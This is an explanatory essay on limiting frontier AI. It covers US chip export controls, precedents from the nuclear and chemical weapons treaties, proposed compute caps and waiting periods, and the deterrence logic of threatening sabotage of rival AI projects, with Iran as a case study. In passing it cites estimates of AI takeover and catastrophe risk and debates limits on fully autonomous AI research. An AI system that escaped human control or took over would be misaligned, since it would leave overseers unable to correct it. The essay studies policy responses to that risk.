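The United States has limited sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with weaker versions that complied, and the government tightened the limits a year later. The United States also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chip-making machines. As in London in 1975, an American limit would have been less effective if another supplier had sold what the United States withheld.

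In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, the main AI chip Nvidia was still selling to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and said the rule would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter, when it expected to sell $45 billion of products:

$8 billion ÷ ($45 billion + $8 billion) = 15 percent of the sales it would otherwise have made

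$8 billion × 4 = $32 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of US GDP

AMD, a smaller competitor, expected the controls to cost it $1.5 billion in 2025. As a share of the exporting country's economy, the chip sales at stake were therefore slightly larger than the Brazilian contract that West Germany refused to give up, and many times larger than France's contract for a plant in Pakistan.

The United States soon relaxed its restriction on the H20, and by August 2025 it had agreed to license the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it, and in October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent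 of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026.

The retreat suggests that commercial interests can weaken even a limit aimed at a rival. Nvidia argued that the controls would help Chinese competitors, and nuclear history partly supports this, since India, Pakistan and Brazil all developed technology that exporters had tried to withhold. But these programmes took years, and the exporting government may want that delay.

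Export controls also benefit the exporter in a way that limiting its own development does not. If the United States blocks chip sales to China, American companies can still use the chips, and when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell some of the withheld supply to other customers. A cap on American frontier AI would reduce what American companies could build at home.

Carter's deferral of reprocessing is the nearest nuclear precedent for such a cap, because it restricted American companies at home. It stopped a business that was losing money and left the country's reactors running. At the London talks, the suppliers argued about what to sell to other countries, and none proposed to stop building reactors for themselves.

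## Could limits on AI leave most of its economic value in place?

Governments could limit frontier AI without restricting the products people already use, and some proposals would even give customers more computing power. Protecting the value people expect from the next models is much harder, because the same advances make models more useful and more dangerous. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties each kept an industry running while restricting weapons it could help make, but those industries lost little by giving up what the treaties banned.

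### Reactors in return for restraint

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular attention to developing countries. This promise didn't oblige suppliers to sell any particular plant, but most members needed only reactors and imported fuel.

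The United Arab Emirates went further than the treaty required by giving up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States. A South Korean consortium then built it four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. Since 2019 the IAEA has also kept a store of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run one large reactor for about three years, for members whose supply is cut off for political reasons.

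Many developing countries got much less, because they couldn't afford reactors. They received help with uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, mostly through an IAEA fund that aims to raise just under €100 million a year in voluntary contributions. Many also resented the 1970s export limits as a breach of Article IV. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, but in 2008 the exporters agreed to sell it reactors and fuel, so it gained the main commercial benefit of membership while keeping its bombs.

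### How the chemical industry accepted inspections

Chemicals are a closer match for AI than reactors are, because nearly every industry depends on them. Vaynman and Volpe put the chemical industry's output at $3–4 trillion a year, from thousands of plants, many of which could switch to making weapons. Yet all but four countries have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997.

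Under the convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount suited to that use. Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely inspectors watch particular chemicals.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medical research |
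| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare more than 1 tonne a year, and inspectors may visit above 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | Plants declare more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit above 200 tonnes |

Chlorine is not on any of the lists, although Vaynman and Volpe place it in Schedule 3. Companies can make it without declaring it as a scheduled chemical, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

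Negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. Negotiators then turned to commercial plants. Governments worried that inspectors would learn trade secrets or see unrelated military work, so they settled on "managed access", which lets inspectors into a site but allows the host to lock away documents and cover sensitive equipment. At a pesticide factory, for example, inspectors might choose rooms at random and test samples with an instrument set to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they could find a nerve agent without learning how the pesticide is made.

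Chemical companies helped write these procedures. Many already dealt with government pollution and safety inspectors, so they knew how to protect confidential information during a visit. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because from 2000 its members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. The American industry's trade association warned the Senate that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports.

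The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample to the claim that economic importance prevents restraint, but armies had little use for the weapons they gave up. Specialised units had used gas for a narrow range of tasks, and the countries with the largest stocks also had nuclear weapons. The ban also cost companies almost nothing in sales, because sarin had hardly any civilian buyers.

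Industry doesn't always help arms control, either. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for biological weapons, partly to protect the trade secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. Inspections also didn't guarantee compliance with the chemical weapons treaty, since Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

A ban on AI systems built to design pathogens would, like the ban on sarin, lose little economic value because few customers would want them. But a ban on the next general-purpose model could lose much more, since it would be closer to forbidding the chemical industry to develop new products.

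### What different AI limits would leave alone

Proposals to limit AI differ greatly in what they forbid.

| Design | What it forbids | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring large training runs | Undeclared runs | Any development that companies report |
| A cap above today's frontier | Training above the cap | Existing models and somewhat larger ones |
| A ban on superintelligence | Training and research that lead towards it | Existing models and small new ones |
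| A waiting period | Using a new model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days | Sales, safety work and research with older models |
| A cap on research compute | Spending more than a set share of compute on better capabilities | Customer services and safety research |

Declarations preserve nearly all of AI's value but remove little of the risk, because a company can report a dangerous project and continue with it. Their main use is to make other limits enforceable. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this might work. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it helps to improve capabilities,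 and publish the totals.

On the proposal's website, they concede that this basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company allowed to use 15 percent on capabilities could secretly use 21 percent, or two-fifths more than its limit.

A compute cap above today's frontier would cost nothing until developers reached it. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute, which governments could set at any level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that most use training compute to identify potentially dangerous models. It also notes a dispute over whether to count compute used after the original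 training. Uncounted compute and better algorithms could make models more capable under the cap, so a cap set high enough to cost little might not prevent developers from building a dangerous model.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chose a much lower threshold. Their draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The imaginary 100,000-chip cluster would reach the higher figure within a working day:

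10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

Under the proposed treaty, people could continue to use existing models, but companies could not train replacements on the same scale. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation the treaty would permit. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms could still make small models dangerous. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

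This treaty would cover much more of the risk than a high cap, and large projects would struggle to evade it unless they could hide their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They expect it might have to last for decades. The treaty would therefore preserve most of AI's present value but perhaps only a small part of its future value.

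Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower restriction. An international project would have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Letting companies train large models for other purposes would preserve more value, but a company could say it was building an office assistant and later use the model for AI research.

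### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal from an AI company's leader. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The legislation he outlines would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026).

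The waiting period targets AI that builds its own successors. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, though a regulator could lengthen the wait. The company could sell the model during that time, so customers would lose little at first from the wait itself.

The waiting period would also delay AI progress only briefly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of 126 days for superintelligence. The delay exceeds 60 days because the company has to wait again with later models. It isn't much longer because researchers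 can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

Gould and Bostock contrast their result with the "year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing down. But they modelled only the waiting period, and the government's power to block models could add more time.

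A company might also evade the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. In his estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement. Safety work could be another loophole, since a better way to control a model can also make it more useful. Larsen and Dean would therefore count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

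Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, rather than the recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign of investor pressure. The company also postponed the original training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling that "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. A delay can therefore hurt a company commercially without slowing AI much, although Anthropic also used the time to improve security.

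### Moving compute from research to customers

A cap on research compute might gain more time while preserving current services. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 64 to 19 percent, and the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think even that delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on a more lasting policy.

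In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on AI R&D compute as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. A cap would slow research immediately, while a waiting period would have more effect later, so they would ideally combine the two. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a stricter but simpler option, in which companies temporarily stop improving their models and spend all their compute on serving users. Auditors could check this more easily because they wouldn't have to decide which research was allowed.

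### Sharing AI with countries that accept limits

A country with no frontier AI company might want something in return for promising not to build one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would inspect AI projects and also help members obtain skills and computing infrastructure. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the NPT, would give only countries that joined access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would similarly offer members AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

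Horowitz and Kahn doubt such a bargain would work. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can reward restraint only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. If freely available models are good enough for most businesses and armies, a country has less reason to give up anything for chips. Chips are also a risky reward, because the recipient might use them for forbidden training.

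Suppliers could reduce that risk by running models for other countries instead of exporting chips. This would resemble selling reactor fuel and taking it back after use, since customers would get the benefit without the most dangerous technology. They would also fear being cut off, as fuel buyers do. An internationally controlled reserve of computing time, like the uranium store in Kazakhstan, might ease that fear.

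Money alone would probably not be enough. Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, its French organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing in developing countries. Americans spend roughly $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, and 1% of that would be $8.4 billion. That is many times the IAEA's fund for technical help, but small compared with the $600 billion a year that a one-year joint freeze could cost the world until developers caught up. Access to existing models could be worth more to developing countries than the payments.

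### What if most of the value is still to come?

A limit that exempts current products would still be expensive if most of AI's expected value depends on better models. In the Wachters' middle scenario, future advances add almost three times as much to US GDP as the advance that companies are already paying to exploit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that slowing AI could also delay scientific discoveries and new cures. Amodei, who takes this concern seriously, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

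Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows that protecting current customers could be the wrong choice. In his model, a company can take compute for safety research from serving current customers or from developing better models. Taking it from development delays improvements for future customers. If those improvements are valuable enough, giving current customers worse service sacrifices less value.

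In Gan's main example, taking the compute from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The rules he tested that also slowed research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. But he limits how long a rule may delay new capabilities, so his result doesn't rule out that a longer delay would be safer. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe would also be a strong reason to consider a longer delay.

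The main reply is that a short delay postpones these benefits without destroying them. Suppose that superintelligence would immediately end all deaths from cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and that a waiting period delayed it by 126 days:

10 million × 126 ÷ 365 = about 3.5 million deaths

3.5 million ÷ 8.2 billion people = about 0.04 percent

That would be a terrible loss. But the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points.

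Companies can also find more uses for the models they already have. IFP suggests that if automated AI research became too dangerous, governments could encourage companies to shift compute and staff to spreading existing AI and developing new applications. Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast" after a slowdown. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States would not necessarily lose its position, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

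These replies work well for a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two, but are much weaker for a ban lasting decades. Many people would die before the benefits arrived, and people would eventually run out of new uses for existing models. Scher and colleagues defend such a ban by arguing that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

A longer limit would preserve more value if it covered only fully autonomous AI research, which customers don't need in order to use better models. Companies could still improve their products under human direction, but more slowly than if AI did all the research.

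## What could a deterrent threat demand when AI carries so much of the economy?

A government that threatens sabotage might persuade a rival to accept inspections or to keep people in charge of AI research. It would be very unlikely to persuade the rival to shut down its AI industry, because obeying would do about as much economic damage as the sabotage. The economy's dependence on AI therefore limits threats to fairly narrow demands, and even those can fail. Iran could have imported fuel for its reactors, yet it refused to give up enrichment under threat, and it still refused after the United States and Israel attacked it twice.

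### When does it pay to give in?

A threat works only if its target expects to be better off complying than defying. That depends on four quantities:

- C is the cost of complying, including any gains the target hoped to make from the forbidden activity.
- L is the loss the target would suffer if the other government carried out its threat.
- p is the probability of an attack if the target defies the demand.
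- q is the probability of an attack even if the target complies.

A target that defies the threat can expect to lose p × L. If it complies, it loses C for certain and can still expect to lose q × L. So it should comply if:

C + qL < pL

C < (p − q)L

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a credible will to attack and a penalty larger than the gains from defiance. The list omits a credible promise to leave a compliant country alone, which would keep q low. If the target expects an attack whatever it does, p − q is zero and the threat gives it no reason to give up anything.

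In the examples below, all the numbers are invented, and the target's AI programme is worth 100.

| Demand and penalty | C | L | p | q | (p − q)L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the programme or lose it | 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | Defy |
| Give up autonomous research or lose the programme | 25 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | Comply |
| Give up autonomous research or suffer a delay | 25 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | Defy |
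| Give up autonomous research, but probably face attack anyway | 25 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | Defy |
| Halt the programme or lose it and much else | 100 | 250 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 125 | Comply |

### What if obeying costs as much as being attacked?

The top row of the table is an objection that three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, made soon after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even a believable threat might not stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". In either case, the country loses its programme. If C equals L, the condition becomes:

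L < (p − q)L

This could be true only if p − q were greater than 1, which is impossible for two probabilities. Even if defiance made an attack certain and compliance ruled one out, the target would be indifferent between them. If the difference were any smaller, the target should carry on and hope to avoid an attack.

The objection is decisive if the demand is to stop everything and the penalty is only the loss of the programme. It is weaker if a government demands a halt to frontier development alone. A country that complied would keep its data centres and existing models, some of which an attack might destroy, so it could lose more by refusing (L) than by complying (C).

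However, an attack might destroy much less than the whole programme. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries kept developing AI, but more slowly. The games are a small sample, but if they are realistic, L is only the loss from a delay, and a threat could fail even when it demands little.

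A government can raise L by threatening things outside the AI programme. MIRI calls this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the forbidden project more likely to fail. Wildeford doubts that mutual sabotage would work, but he explains how a threat of war is supposed to. If China would risk war to avoid American domination, the United States might do better to concede some AI development than to fight. War would be damaging enough to satisfy the condition even for a broad demand. But it would also be terrible for China, so American leaders might not believe the threat.

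C may also be much larger than the economic loss. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, or fears that its rival will build it first, would give up far more than growth by stopping. MIRI adds that private development may make leaders more reluctant to intervene, because they fear hurting their companies' chance of winning. A threatening government can reduce part of C by accepting the same limit itself, so that its rival would not fall behind by complying.

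### Which demands could an AI-dependent economy accept?

| Demand | What the target gives up economically | Does entanglement rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Some commercial secrets and the cost of inspections | No |
| No fully autonomous AI research | Some future growth, but no present product | No |
| A cap on training | The growth that larger models would have brought | Yes, if the cap is low and lasts for years |
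| A halt to the sector | Construction, future models and perhaps existing services | Yes, unless the alternative is something like war |

Demanding transparency would cost the economy least, but a government may find it hard to enforce that demand by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know which project has gone far enough to justify sabotage. Otherwise, it would have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI. MIRI knows of no precedent for that and expects countries to resist it as blackmail. Inspections could also give a rival a list of targets, so a country might fear that complying would make it easier to attack.

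A ban on fully autonomous research, MAIM's main red line, would disrupt little work today. Anthropic reported that none of its research was fully autonomous in the summer of 2026, so the ban would not have stopped any of its work at the time. The ban will become harder to accept if companies cross the line and reorganise around automated research, because they would then have to dismantle a working system. The main obstacle is strategic. A country that wants to dominate its rivals would have to give up what might be its fastest route to superintelligence, even if customers would notice no difference.

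The cost of a training cap depends on its level and how long it lasts. Suppose that a rival demands a five-year freeze on more capable models, which would otherwise add 1.5 points to US growth each year, the Goldman Sachs figure. The loss would rise steadily from zero to 7.5 percent of GDP, averaging 3.75 percent:

5 years × 3.75 percent × $33.6 trillion = $6.3 trillion

With the invented probabilities from the top row of the table, the rival would have to threaten a loss of more than:

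$6.3 trillion ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = $12.6 trillion

That exceeds the $10.3 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the entire US buildout to cost through 2032. Even threatening to destroy all of those data centres would not be enough, unless losing them also badly damaged the rest of the economy. If better models added only half a percentage point to annual growth, as the IMF estimates, a threatened loss of $4.2 trillion would be enough. Neither calculation counts losses after the freeze ends, and both growth forecasts include gains that would continue during the freeze.

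The demands an economy could most easily accept are also among the hardest to check, because inspectors can measure the size of a cluster more easily than how autonomous its research is. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. A government making the threat would know sooner if a rival crossed that line, but it would have to make a much more severe threat for compliance to be worthwhile.

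### Does dependence on AI strengthen a threat or weaken it?

A country that relies heavily on AI has more to lose from an attack, so entanglement raises L and, in one sense, makes the country easier to threaten. The same buildings may serve a research laboratory, a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's records. If they fail, customers with no connection to frontier AI suffer too, and lenders and pension funds would also take losses.

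A government is less likely to carry out a threat against data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. Its leaders would have to justify the harm to patients and bank customers, and international law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with their military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run consumer services, but that restriction protects fewer people if companies use the same chips for research at night and customers by day.

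Suppose, again with invented numbers, that entanglement doubles L from 100 to 200 but halves p from 0.6 to 0.3:

Before: (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 50

After: (0.3 − 0.1) × 200 = 40

The threat is weaker, although an attack would do twice as much damage. If p had fallen only to 0.5, the result would have been 80, and the threat would have been stronger. Nobody knows whether the increase in damage or the fall in p would have the larger effect in practice.

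Entanglement affects broad and narrow demands differently because it also raises the cost of giving up AI as a whole. If a government demands a halt to the sector, C rises along with L, and the threat becomes little more effective. If it demands only that people stay in charge of AI research, C may hardly change while L grows. Entanglement could therefore help a government enforce a narrow demand, provided its rival still believes the threat.

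Shared supply chains spread the harm further. American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and China spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on imported chips of all kinds. Interrupting production at those suppliers would hurt American and Chinese companies, as well as phone and car makers elsewhere. It would also punish Taiwan and South Korea for a project they did not run. Even an attack confined to one country could reduce orders for foreign equipment and lower the value of shares held around the world.

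A July 2026 RAND report considers futures in which AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains, information systems and labour markets. It covers accidents and other failures more than sabotage, but the effects of sabotage could spread through the same connections. In an article for Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt themselves write that AI "touches nearly everything", which they think could make rivalry over it more complex than the Cold War.

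There are also military reasons to doubt the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects much more vulnerable than Mazarr does, because the projects depend on large data centres and fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have lax security.

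But civilian and foreign losses don't always prevent an attack. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran targeted ships in the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's main oil routes. The United States later blockaded Iranian ports. Magdy and Lee (2026), in *Mediators working to broker US-Iran deal*, reported in late September that the conflict had damaged the global economy and that repeated efforts to make shipping safe had failed. The United States and Israel had attacked even though the danger to oil supplies was obvious before the war.

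### Iran and the demand to stop enriching

In September 2025, three months after the first American strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja called MAIM a form of preemption like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That campaign demanded little of Iran in economic terms. Russia already supplied the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, so Iran could have given up its enrichment plants without losing any electricity.

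The American terms were still very broad. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reported that American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent limits. Iran offered instead to pause enrichment for some years or reduce it to 1.5 percent. The two sides may not have agreed on what the demand was. Less than a week earlier, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said that the United States was not asking for zero enrichment (Reuters, *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says*, 2026).

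The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it stopped enriching uranium. By his account, the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity". In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Davenport (2026) explains that Iran sees enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and a right under the NPT. Supplying American fuel would also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could have blocked. Davenport is a strong critic of the war and had not seen Iran's written proposal, but she drew on recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings.

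Iran also had little reason to think that compliance would keep it safe. In 2015 it had accepted a narrower demand, a 3.67 percent cap on enrichment, in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018 even though Iran was complying. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran during negotiations. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, less than 48 hours after talks that the Omani mediator said had made substantial progress. The negotiators had agreed to meet again on 2 March.

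Davenport thinks that probably nothing short of complete surrender to the American demands would have prevented the February attack. If she is right, an attack was likely whether Iran refused the demands or met only some of them. With a partial concession, Iran would have given something up and been almost no safer.

The attacks also changed what the United States could threaten next. Its director of national intelligence told Congress in March that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. Once a government has destroyed the plants, it has to find something else to threaten, while the target still has to decide whether to give up its right to rebuild.

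The American position softened after a ceasefire paused the fighting on 8 April. In May, Trump suggested that he might accept a 20-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reported that by mid-June Trump had mentioned 15 years and Iran wanted fewer.

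That month the two countries signed a memorandum that combined a narrower demand with rewards and assurances. The *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (Iran Watch, 2026) committed Iran not to acquire nuclear weapons and to dilute its enriched uranium, at a minimum, under IAEA supervision. It left enrichment for a final agreement. The United States promised to lift its blockade, allow oil sales and help develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Both sides also promised not to attack each other. Such rewards offset some of what a state loses by complying, so a smaller threat can get the same result.

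The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the memorandum, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The 60 days set aside for negotiations ended in August without a final agreement. In September, *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* (Ravid, 2026) reported a new offer to ease sanctions and release frozen assets.

Iran's public position had hardened by November. Its security chief repeated that enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A few days later Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to suspend or reduce enrichment, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. In early December Araghchi said diplomacy was still possible but the United States would first have to earn Iran's trust, according to Xinhua's *Tehran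 never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He added that Iran was ready for another war.

Iran shows that a threat can fail even when the economic cost of complying is low. The 2015 agreement suggests that a narrower demand had a better chance, at least when paired with sanctions relief. South Korea's decision to give up its reprocessing plant in 1976 is consistent with this, because the country relied on American protection and could expect compliance to make it safer. A threat over AI would face the same problems of pride and trust, and a broad demand would also carry a large economic cost. The United States and China could do each other far more harm than Iran could do to the United States, which makes an attack less likely but much more dangerous.

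### Could a threat help without stopping a programme?

In reply to the RAND objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps pursuing superintelligence. A state could reserve its most serious threats for especially risky methods, such as fully autonomous research, to encourage the rival to choose safer ones. In the table of invented examples, this replaces a demand that costs 100 with one that costs 25. The rival might also divert money from research to protecting its project, which would slow the project even if nobody attacked.

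This is a good answer for threats with narrow aims, but anyone who gives it concedes much of the objection to demanding a complete halt. Slowing a rival by making it protect itself could also weaken later threats, because a better-protected project has less to lose from an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its project and rejects negotiations would confirm its belligerent intentions. But a country that only feared an attack would also have good reason to protect its data centres.

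Hendrycks and Khoja also expect threats to lead to cooperation. They think states won't rush to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and the danger of mutual sabotage could provide one. Once inspectors could detect violations, rivals might agree to limits they would not accept on trust. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja consider versions with verification more stable.

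Iran provides some evidence for both sides of that argument. After the June 2025 strikes, it suspended inspectors' access to the bombed sites, so force made the programme harder to observe. A year later, a second war produced a memorandum that included IAEA supervision, though Iran then said it didn't plan to let inspectors into the damaged sites before a final agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that attacks can't remove Iran's ability to build a bomb and that a verifiable agreement with clear benefits has the best chance of dissuading it from building one.

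Some of the RAND critics would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, partly so that the United States would not have to slow its own progress. Mazarr also wants resilience, and he wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a single moment when it had to strike.

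Resilience would reduce L, and an unconditional promise not to attack would reduce both p and q. Both measures would make war less likely but leave each country with less leverage over the other's research. A promise not to attack a rival as long as it kept people in charge of its AI research would reduce only q. That would make a narrow demand easier to accept, if the rival believed the promise and inspectors could tell whether the rival was complying.
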